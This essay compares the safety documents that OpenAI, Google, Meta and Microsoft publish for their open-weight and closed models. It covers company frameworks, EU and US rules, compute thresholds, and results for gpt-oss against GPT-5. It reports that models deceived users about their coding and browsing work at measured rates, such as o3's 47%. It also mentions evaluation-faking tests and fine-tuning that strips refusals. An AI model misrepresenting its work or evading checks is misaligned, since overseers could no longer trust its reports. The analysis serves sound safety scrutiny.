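# Published safety documentation for open and closed AI models from the same developer

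## Safety documents and the models compared

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft each release some AI models that anyone can download and offer others only through their own services. They publish safety documents with most releases, describing the risks they tested for, the results and sometimes their reasons for releasing the model. Comparing one company's documents for the two kinds of model is useful because a developer that has written a detailed safety report on one model knows how to write one. If its report on another model is less detailed, that model may carry less risk, or the company may have put in less effort.

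An open-weight model is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds to an input. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source" because the training data usually stays private and the licence may carry conditions. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta chose its own licence, with limited commercial terms, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

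### What changes when the weights are public

The developer of a closed model can filter requests and responses, watch for suspicious patterns of use, and close accounts. It also decides who gets access and when. Google limited Gemini 4 Carbon, its most capable model of November 2026, to cybersecurity professionals for two weeks before paying customers could use it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet*. A developer can also end access. Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026) describes how Google removed Gemini 4 Argon from the menu of its Gemini app about seven weeks after launch. Google probably did this because a newer model did the same work better, but it could do the same over a safety problem.

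Meta has no such option with Muse Spark Open, because anyone who downloaded the weights keeps them, whatever Meta later learns about the model. Companies that host the model for others can add their own filters, but a user with enough hardware can run it without a host. Meta says two high-end Apple desktops are enough.

Training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its weights, and further training, known as fine-tuning, can also remove those refusals. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI warns that determined attackers could remove the refusals this way or train the model directly for harm, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

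If a closed model declines 99% of harmful requests in a test, users will see roughly that rate for as long as the developer keeps the service as it was during the test. For an open-weight model, the figure describes only the copy the developer released, and an attacker may use a modified one. The model's capability after someone has tried to strip its protections matters more. A developer that underestimates a closed model can also correct the mistake after release, which is much harder when the weights are already on thousands of machines. One might therefore expect documents for open-weight models to contain more evidence about raw ability and less about the safeguards of a service.

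Outside researchers can test open weights for years without asking permission, so the developer's document is not the only possible evidence about a model's safety. Meta makes a version of this argument when it says open releases help advance safety work across the field. But outside testing starts after the release, too late to inform the decision to publish the weights.

Microsoft now licenses the weights of its in-house MAI models to customers who want to fine-tune them, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*. Microsoft can choose these customers and bind them by contract, which is impossible with anonymous downloads. This comparison treats the MAI models as closed because the public cannot download their weights, though they are a less clear case than models that never leave their developer's servers.

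### Model cards, system cards and technical reports

The model card is the oldest of the formats. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues (2019) proposed that developers attach a short document to every trained model, giving its intended uses, the data behind it, its test results and its known limits. They were mostly concerned with fairness, and wanted results broken down by groups such as age and gender so that a good average could not hide a model's failures for some people. They did not ask developers to report whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. They demonstrated the format on a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments.

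A system card covers the safeguards and product around a model as well as the model itself. Meta used the term in 2022 for explanations of how systems such as Instagram's feed ranking work. The system card that OpenAI attached to its GPT-4 technical report in March 2023 is much closer to what the term now means. It describes the model's dangerous abilities, attempts to break the model, and countermeasures. A technical report describes how a developer built a model and how well it performs, and often includes a safety section. Microsoft published one for Phi-4, an open-weight model.

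The companies do not use these names consistently, so a document's title is a poor guide to its depth. OpenAI says it calls its gpt-oss document a model card because other people will build the systems around the model and make their own decisions about safety. That is a fair reason, but the document also contains tests for severe risks that Mitchell and colleagues did not have in mind. Google uses "model card" for both its open and its closed models, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes the format as "simple, structured overviews".

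Safety sections cover fairly similar material, whatever the title. Dangerous-capability tests measure how far a model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by troubleshooting a virology experiment or attacking a simulated computer network. The company uses the results in applying its safety framework, which is its published policy on severe risks. Refusal tests measure how often the model declines harmful requests, and developers often have a second language model grade the answers. A high refusal score is not evidence of low capability, because a model can refuse nearly everything and still have dangerous knowledge.

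In red-teaming, people or other models search more freely for failures that a fixed test would miss. Behaviour tests cover what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, lists sections on whether the model respects restrictions, deceives users about its coding work or fakes good behaviour under evaluation. A full document then describes the safeguards and ends with a release decision, which is the argument from all these results that the company may release the model.

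### The pairs

The table compares each open-weight model with closed models from the same company. Where possible, it includes one closed model released around the same time as the open model and a more recent one, because documentation practices have changed quickly.

| Developer | Open-weight model | Closed models | How they are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (5 August 2025) | GPT-5 (7 August 2025); GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | Separate models; OpenAI trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those behind its closed o3 |
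| Google | Gemma 4 (2 April 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025); Gemini 4 Argon (30 September 2026) and Carbon (10 November 2026) | Google built Gemma 4 from Gemini 3 research and technology |
| Meta | Llama 4 (5 April 2025) | Muse Spark (8 April 2026) | Llama 4 predates the overhaul of Meta's AI work that produced Muse |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer (10 August 2026) | Muse Spark; Muse Wonder (12 October 2026) | Same Muse family |
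| Meta | Muse Spark Open (15 October 2026) | Muse Spark; Muse Wonder | An open-weight version of Muse Spark with extra safety training |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 (December 2024) | MAI-Thinking-1 (available by November 2026); MAI Code 2 and six others (17 November 2026) | Separate lines: Phi came out of Microsoft Research, MAI out of Microsoft AI |

New closed models have come out faster than new open ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November 2026, covers a successor to GPT-6 Astra, while the releases that OpenAI lists between 9 July and 4 November 2026 include no open-weight model. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced that Google had added a 12-billion-parameter size to Gemma 4 in June. But Gemma 4 was still the base for the family's specialised models in early December, when Google released CellGemma, which predicts how cells respond to drugs.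 Razzaq (2026) describes that model in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*.

Meta is the exception. It launched a new closed flagship and a large open-weight model within three days of each other, though the two are not equals. Newsbricks' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Advanced Coding* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calling Muse Wonder "a much larger and more advanced class of models" than Muse Spark.

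Microsoft's open and closed models are the least closely matched. For years its products relied on the most advanced models from OpenAI and others, so it had no closed flagship of its own to compare with Phi. But by July 2026 Microsoft was moving some app features to its own MAI models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*. Its most ambitious model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2, was still in the later stages of training in mid-October, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Many of the finished MAI models specialize in tasks such as coding or transcription, and nobody would expect a transcription model to come with the same tests as a general one.

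The more closely two models are related, the more likely it is that test results for one apply to the other. Results from tests of Muse Spark's chemistry knowledge probably apply fairly well to Muse Spark Open. Its refusal scores may not, because Meta gave the open version additional safety training. There is no comparable reason to assume that a result for Phi holds for MAI, or vice versa.

### Four questions for every pair

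The documents vary too much in length and format to compare page by page, but the same four questions apply to all of them.

1. **Which risks have numerical results?** A statement that a company takes biological risk seriously gives a reader nothing to check. Nor does a general assurance: in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, a product page, the safety paragraph promises the same infrastructure security protocols as for Google's proprietary models. That concerns how Google protects its systems, and leaves open what the model can do in the wrong hands.

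2. **Which version did the developer test?** It may be the model as released, or a "helpful-only" copy with training to stop it refusing, which gives a cleaner reading of ability. It may be a copy after malicious fine-tuning, where the developer plays the attacker and makes the model as dangerous as it can. For a closed model it may also be the whole service with the filters on. Size matters too. OpenAI describes its severe-risk tests of gpt-oss as tests of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models.

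3. **Is the method clear enough to interpret the result?** A score of 40% on questions about faulty laboratory procedures could be alarming or trivial. It becomes readable once one knows, as the gpt-oss card explains, that 19 scientists with PhDs took the same test and their median score was 42%. Comparisons between models need the same care. In one of its biology tests OpenAI let its own models browse the web and ran rival open models without browsing. Because OpenAI discloses this, a reader can allow for it.

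4. **Does the developer explain the release decision?** OpenAI's case for gpt-oss had two parts: the larger model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk even after hostile training, and other open models were already about as capable in biology. One can dispute this. The second part in particular would let every developer point to the last one's release. But the steps are there to dispute. In its announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta states that the model met the thresholds its framework requires for release, and leaves the detail to the model card and a later report.

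A document can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. For example, it can give precise scores for the wrong version of a model, and these may be less useful than a rough result for the right version.

### Why length and openness can mislead

Closed flagships have the longer safety documents, but a ten-page document with the right test could be better, because much of a long document may have little to do with the question at hand. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, the chapter on monitorability (roughly, whether an observer can catch misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning) takes up 28 pages, from page 43 until the chapter on severe risks starts on page 71. Both subjects are important, but the monitorability chapter adds nothing to a reader's knowledge of the model's skill in biology. Other material is included for the record. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator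 thezvi tries to skip the many parts of that system card that "look exactly the way you would expect".

Companies tend to keep their strongest models closed and open the weaker ones, so a shorter safety document for an open-weight model may simply be proportionate. The smallest version of Gemma 4, for phones and similar devices, scored 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, against 84.3% for the largest. It would be odd to demand the same investigation for that model as for Gemini 4 Carbon. If testing has already found a stronger related model to be low-risk, there is even less to find. But a weak open-weight model can improve with fine-tuning, and nobody can recall it, which are both reasons to test it more than its scores alone would suggest. I don't think there is a formula for weighing these considerations.

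Differences between the gpt-oss card and the GPT-6 Astra system card cannot by themselves show that OpenAI holds open-weight models to a lower standard, because the models also differ in capability and practice changed over the thirteen months between them. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b came near its closed o4-mini on the main capability tests, which makes o4-mini a fairer comparison than any flagship. Muse Spark Open and Muse Spark are a closer match still, since one is a version of the other, although six months and a round of extra safety training separate them.

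## How company frameworks and laws decide which models need a full report

Before any testing, a company decides whether a model falls under its safety framework, which sets capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that call for extra safeguards). A model outside the framework may get only a short model card, so two models from the same company can have very unequal safety documents. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft base this decision mainly on capability. The laws mostly use the amount of computing power that went into training. Both approaches tend to leave out smaller and weaker models, which companies often choose for open release, but neither leaves out open-weight models as a class.

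### Whether the model is in scope

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" if no existing safeguards report addresses the risks. Its examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally. They also include any significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights, if the change makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. Distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, count only if they turn out unexpectedly capable. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, decides unclear cases.

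Publishing the weights of a closed model would therefore normally bring it back under review. A new open-weight model with no closed predecessor has to qualify for review based on its abilities. This rule dates from April 2025 and still appears to be the published one, although OpenAI has been changing its practice. OpenAI announced an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage of use.

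Meta has the most explicit rule. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, covers "Frontier AI", and a highly capable general-purpose model can qualify in any of these ways:

- It is reasonably likely to be more capable in a catastrophic risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models anywhere.
- It is reasonably likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already judged able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe without safeguards.
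- Meta used at least 10^26 operations to train it, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

This test is the same for open and closed models. Meta promises a preparedness report, its name for a full safety report, for each "closed or open" Frontier AI release. Its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) repeats that the standards apply to both. A closed model may also become open later, as Muse Spark did in a modified version. The framework gives this as an example of a change that would lead Meta to update the existing report promptly.

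Google's rule depends more on how "frontier" is defined. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks from "the high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models". Its main thresholds are critical capability levels, and the April 2026 version added tracked capability levels in some areas (Google DeepMind, 2025, updated post). The framework would apply in full to a Gemma model only if the model counted as a frontier model or came near one of these levels. If a model reaches a critical level, the framework calls for stronger protection against theft of its weights. Offering those weights for download would defeat that protection, so the framework implies a limit on what Google can release openly. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports the new levels but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment.

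*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, compares twelve company policies, including Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. Under the framework's February 2025 version, Microsoft first runs its most advanced models through benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. Only models that show frontier-level ability get a deeper assessment of weapons, cyberattack and autonomy risks. The entry test is the same for open and closed models, so a small Phi model could leave the process at the first stage even though Microsoft intends to publish its weights.

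### How a small open model drops out

Suppose a company uses the outputs of a strong closed model to train a much smaller one for open release. The small model is weaker than its parent in every risk area and took a fraction of the computing power to train. Under Meta's test, it is not more capable than existing models, and its training falls below 10^26 operations. If it is also weaker than every model that Meta has already judged dangerous, Meta does not have to produce a preparedness report for it. Meta in fact classified Muse Glimmer as outside "Frontier AI". Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark, according to TechCentral.ie.

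The capability level at which a model needs a full report can also rise over time. A company that compares each new model with the most advanced ones may have to write a full report on a model this year but not on an equally capable one two years later, even though the later model's knowledge is just as dangerous. Meta guards against this by comparing models with those it has already judged dangerous, but this works only once it has made such a judgment.

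The argument for a capability-based rule is that riskier models should get more testing. Biology tests need specialists, and their limited time is probably better spent on a model that might cross a threshold than on one that scores far below it. Google DeepMind similarly describes its framework as designed to address risks "in proportion to their severity". A company can also reasonably infer that if a stronger model from the same family cannot give much help with a biological weapon even without safeguards, the weaker one probably can't either. It then gives the weaker model an inferred rating, which is the stronger model's risk level assigned without testing the weaker model in that area.

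A closed model's low risk does not imply that a smaller open version is also low risk if the closed model relied on safeguards. The closed model may have enough biological knowledge to be dangerous but still be acceptable to release because of its filters and monitoring. The open version might retain most of that knowledge without those protections, which would make it more dangerous to release even though it is less capable. So it matters whether the rating applied to the open version describes the closed model's raw ability or its risk after safeguards.

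OpenAI's framework partly allows for this. A footnote says that a distilled or fine-tuned model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if its parent did not cross the High threshold, OpenAI's lower level of dangerous ability. It does not say the same about descendants of a model that did cross it. As OpenAI's flagships reach higher levels (by August 2026 it thought Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks), fewer of its future small models will qualify under this footnote. Meta's rule about models already judged dangerous is narrower. It covers a descendant that is as advanced as the dangerous parent, but could miss one that is slightly weaker and still dangerous.

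A further objection is that outsiders cannot tell whether a company excluded a model carefully if it publishes no risk results. Companies decide for themselves whether a model is in scope, and they often have to do so before running the tests that could show the decision was wrong. Full testing for every small model would be excessive, but a page giving the scope decision, the scores behind it and the model used for comparison would take far less work and answer most of this objection.

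### What the company must test

OpenAI tries to measure what an attacker could get a model to do. Under its framework, it tests a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, using the strongest settings and the best available tools. It also says testers should adapt the tests to the access attackers will have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". OpenAI still treats the result of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model may do in use. This caution matters most when the weights are released, because OpenAI cannot recall them.

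Meta's testers consider attackers who use prompts to get around a closed model's refusals. They must also consider attackers who train the model further if it is open-weight. If Meta is considering releasing a model's weights, it promises to train the model in the relevant dangerous skills to estimate an upper limit on its capabilities.

The planned release can therefore change the rating. In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. It rates a model "moderate or lower" if the model succeeds on fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category. A model that reaches 75% in any category counts provisionally as high-risk, pending harder tests. If a model reached 70% in its best category, and 80% after further training on hacking tasks, it would be rated "moderate or lower" as a closed model that doesn't allow fine-tuning, but would need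 the harder tests before Meta could release it as an open-weight model.

Microsoft's framework also lists fine-tuning as a way to find a model's full abilities. According to their frameworks, then, the companies that describe their testing do not give open models easier tests, and Meta gives them harder ones. An open model that its developer's framework does not cover gets none of this testing.

A high rating is also harder to address when the weights will be public. OpenAI lists several kinds of argument that malicious users will not be able to cause severe harm: the model reliably refuses, monitors catch misuse in time, or only trustworthy people get access. None of these is dependable once anyone can download and retrain the model, so OpenAI would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that an attacker could not restore it. Under Meta's earlier framework, the rule for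 high-risk models was "Do not release". The April 2026 version changed this to "Deploy with mitigations", on condition that the safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta's testing rule suggests that safeguards on an open model should survive retraining by an attacker, and few kinds do.

One clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must find that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision split AI safety experts, and noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". The clause matters more for open-weight models because a rival's published weights stay available, so the baseline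 risk seldom goes back down. But if the rival has put unprotected weights online, it is not obvious how OpenAI could publish its own and remain more protective for long.

### What the company must publish

A model can be in scope without getting a full public report. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", including the scope of the testing, the capability evaluations in each tracked area and the reasoning behind the release decision. If a model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI also describes the safeguards. The framework does not define a major deployment, so OpenAI could in principle test an open-weight model internally, decide that its release is minor, and withhold the results without violating the framework.

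Meta has no such second filter. Every Frontier AI release should get a preparedness report with the risk assessment, test results, safeguards and reasons for the decision in each risk area. Meta also promises to compare the model with similar models and, where available and relevant, with human experts, and to disclose known problems that could make the tests a poor guide to real use. It may remove trade secrets and will try to explain what it removes. The timing is the weak point because Meta promises the report only "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which could be after an open release.

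Microsoft commits in its framework to publish a model's capabilities, limits, relevant evaluations and risk classification, except for details that could help attackers or competitors. Google can state in a model card that a threshold was not reached and leave out the results behind that finding.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

All four companies had promised public safety reporting before any law required it. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to publish reports on all new significant public model releases "within scope". The reports were to cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

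The reporting promise applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the examples of that frontier. The text allows "current" to mean either the frontier of July 2023 or one that moves with each new generation. If it means the July 2023 frontier, many of today's open-weight models are in scope, since a good small model can now outperform the original GPT-4. If the frontier moves, almost no open-weight model qualifies.

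In May 2024 the same four were among the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. They also agreed to be open about how they put this into practice, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Governments and other trusted parties could receive more detail.

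The frameworks described above largely came out of this promise, though Google DeepMind had published its first version four days before the Seoul announcement. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the summit in France. An early version of Meta's framework cites the commitments and uses their scope, applying to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The exclusion of weaker open models therefore dates back at least to the Seoul commitments. Critics have accused some of these companies of breaking their promises, but neither set of commitments came with a regulator or a penalty.

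### The European rules

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Under the basic duties in Article 53, a developer must write technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training.

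A model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two of these duties if the developer also publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. The technical documentation would have gone to the authorities rather than the public, so the exemption deprives the public of less information than it may seem to.

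Whether a model qualifies for the exemption also depends on its licence. gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Muse Spark Open's licence has commercial limits, so it may well not qualify, because the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat restrictions on commercial use or on the number of users as incompatible with the exemption.

The exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 55 also requires the developer of such a model, whatever its licence, to test it (including by adversarial methods), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Article 55 does not itself require a public safety report.

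The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, sets more specific reporting duties. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter send the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report covers the risk assessment, the safeguards and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, as TechCentral.ie also notes, but Article 55 still applies to it. It must show compliance by other means, and the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it doesn't.

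The code also allows a form of inferred rating, in which a developer can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed in full. To qualify, the new model must perform no better on relevant benchmarks and must not differ from the old one in ways that could foreseeably increase systemic risk, including in its safeguards. An open-weight version of a closed model would have difficulty meeting the second condition, because users can alter the model and run it without going through a service.

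### Working out the compute threshold

A model counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since this is hard to establish from outside, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below this threshold as having systemic risk.

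A common approximation for the operations in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each active parameter accounts for about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct the weights.

Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model that Google released in 2025, has 27 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 14 trillion tokens. This gives

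6 × 27 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10^24

or a little under a quarter of the EU threshold. Google would have had to use around 62 trillion tokens to cross it with a model of this size.

Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters. A model of this size would reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold if trained on about 40 trillion tokens (10^25 divided by 6 × 42 billion). That is plausible for Meta, which in 2025 reported training Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens. Scout has only 17 billion active parameters, so the same formula puts its training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

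These estimates are probably somewhat low. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which has become a large part of training for some models. The Commission also counts computing power spent on fine-tuning and on generating synthetic training data. Google trained Gemma 3 partly by distillation from a larger model, and the calculation above ignores the operations used to run that larger model. If a developer turns an existing closed model into an open one, the operations that produced the original also count.

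Compute is a limited measure of risk because a capable open-weight model can stay well below the threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, which greatly reduces computation. gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion at a time, so by the formula above, OpenAI would have needed more than 300 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Yet the model performed close to o4-mini in OpenAI's tests.

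### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, including operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model with 42 billion active parameters would need roughly 400 trillion tokens to reach that threshold through pre-training alone. For this reason, the law probably does not cover most current open-weight models.

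The law makes no exception for open-weight models above its threshold. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers a public download. Before or at the time of release, the developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and publish and follow a safety framework.

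California's deadline is firmer than anything in the company frameworks, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the broader promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still seems mostly voluntary. OpenAI identifies a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as the one it maintains under California law. That document, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May, covers only models that meet the legal definitions in California and the EU. OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, so it could cover an open-weight model well below 10^26 operations.

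New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to be closer to SB 53. It now uses the same 10^26 threshold and is aimed at developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and notify the state of serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act also creates a supervisory office in the state's Department of Financial Services and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

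### Who gets to read it

Some of these duties produce documents that the public never sees, as the table shows for the main ones.

| Rule | What the developer must publish | What goes to authorities |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 53 | Summary of training content | Technical documentation, on request; the open-source exemption can remove this duty |
| EU, systemic-risk models under the Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where needed to manage systemic risk | Full framework and Model Report; serious incident reports |
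| California, SB 53 | Safety framework and a transparency report for each new frontier model | Summaries of risks from internal use; critical incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety framework and transparency reports | Registration details; safety incident reports |

Signatories have to publish the European summaries only if, and only as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can skip them for a "similarly safe or safer" model. OpenAI goes further in its Frontier Governance Framework, promising to publish details of its assessments in system cards or other reports at launch.

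None of these laws normally requires a developer to publish dangerous-capability results for an open-weight model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, such as Gemma 3 27B on the estimate above. Whether outsiders see such results depends on the company's own framework and its willingness to publish more than it has promised.

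## OpenAI: gpt-oss compared with GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later, so changes in its practice over time can explain little of the difference between their safety documents. It also ran many of the same tests on both. GPT-5 is a group of models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) concentrates on gpt-5-main, which answers most questions quickly, and gpt-5-thinking, which works through harder ones in a long written chain of thought. Of these, gpt-5-thinking is the closer match to the gpt-oss models, which also reason before they answer. The gpt-oss figures below are for the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, unless the text names gpt-oss-20b.

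| Question | gpt-oss card | GPT-5 card |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks have numerical results? | Disallowed content, jailbreaks, conflicting instructions, hallucination, bias and three categories of severe risk | The same areas, plus deception, sycophancy, prompt injection and harmful image requests |
| Which version did OpenAI test? | The models as released; for biology and cybersecurity, also copies of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI had trained to be dangerous | The models as released; helpful-only copies for some severe risks; the finished product in some red-teaming |
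| Is the method clear enough to interpret the result? | Mostly: it includes question counts, human scores and numbers of attempts | Mostly: it has the same details, plus confidence intervals and the prompts for grading factual claims |
| Does OpenAI explain the release decision? | Yes: the model stayed below High after hostile training and added little to what open models could already do | Yes: OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology as a precaution and added safeguards |

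The GPT-5 card covers more kinds of behaviour. The gpt-oss card goes further into what an attacker could do with the weights.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

Both documents include an old set of harmful requests, which OpenAI now considers too easy, and a harder set called Production Benchmarks. The harder set has long conversations that resemble real use, and a second model grades whether the responses break OpenAI's policies. On this set, where 1 would mean no unsafe responses, gpt-oss-120b's scores ranged from 0.692 for advice on non-violent wrongdoing to 0.967 for sexual content involving minors. It scored higher than the closed o4-mini in nine of the eleven categories and tied in one. It did worse on violent wrongdoing, scoring 0.817 against o4-mini's 0.845, though OpenAI mentions this weakness only for gpt-oss-20b.

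gpt-5-thinking generally matched or beat its predecessor o3 on these benchmarks. The faster gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. In discussing the hate result, OpenAI gives o4-mini a score of 0.724, whereas the gpt-oss card gives the same model 0.795 in the category of the same name. OpenAI does caution that it tests the latest versions of its live models and that scores may vary slightly. But this difference is larger than the gap between gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini in seven of the eleven categories. Comparisons within one document are therefore safer than comparisons between the two, even for documents from the same week.

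The same caution applies to the next table. The first four rows give the share of safe responses when OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests. The last two give results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, which the models answered without web access.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks: non-violent crime | 97.9% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
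| Jailbreaks: violence | 98.3% | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| Jailbreaks: abuse, disinformation and hate | 99.3% | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| Jailbreaks: sexual content | 98.9% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| SimpleQA: correct answers | 16.8% | 55% | 46% |
| SimpleQA: wrong answers | 78.2% | 40% | 47% |

gpt-oss-120b resisted these jailbreaks better than gpt-5-main, the model behind most ChatGPT answers at the time. So OpenAI doesn't seem to have neglected refusal training because the weights would be public.

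OpenAI taught gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, while it trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", in which the model helps as much as the policy allows instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal. OpenAI describes this as its latest approach and does not explain why it did not use this approach for the open models, which it released in the same week as GPT-5.

### Hallucination and deception

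On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b answered 78.2% of questions incorrectly and gpt-oss-20b 91.4%. OpenAI says this is expected because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more, and that browsing would reduce the problem.

Lack of knowledge explains why gpt-oss got so few answers right, but not why it got so many wrong, because a model can also decline to answer. Subtracting its correct and wrong answers leaves only about 5% of questions that gpt-oss-120b declined. The smallest GPT-5 model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, got even fewer right (11%), but it was wrong on only 31% and presumably declined the other 58%. By August 2025, then, OpenAI could train a small model to decline when it didn't know the answer, but gpt-oss seems to have benefited little from this.

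For gpt-oss, OpenAI also reports results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. gpt-oss-120b hallucinated on 49.1% of them and o4-mini on 36.1%. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a language model to check the facts in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with browsing on. The language model agreed with human judges about 75% of the time. Responses from gpt-5-thinking were 78% less likely than o3's to contain a major factual error. OpenAI could probably have run gpt-oss on the same prompts, and the result would have told a developer building a chatbot more than trivia questions without web access.

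The most important omission from the gpt-oss card is deception, which OpenAI defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or what it has done. To measure it, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking coding tasks with obstacles it could not overcome and questions that required broken browsing tools. The model was deceptive in 17% of the coding cases and 11% of the browsing cases, compared with 47% and 61% for o3. In conversations representative of real use, an automated monitor flagged about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 4.8% of o3's as deceptive.

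OpenAI reports no deception test for gpt-oss and gives no reason for leaving it out. Yet it trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those behind o3, the model with the high deception rates, and designed it to use tools, including browsing and running code. A company considering gpt-oss as a coding agent would want to know how often it falsely reports finishing a task. The rate could be much lower than o3's, but the card contains no evidence either way.

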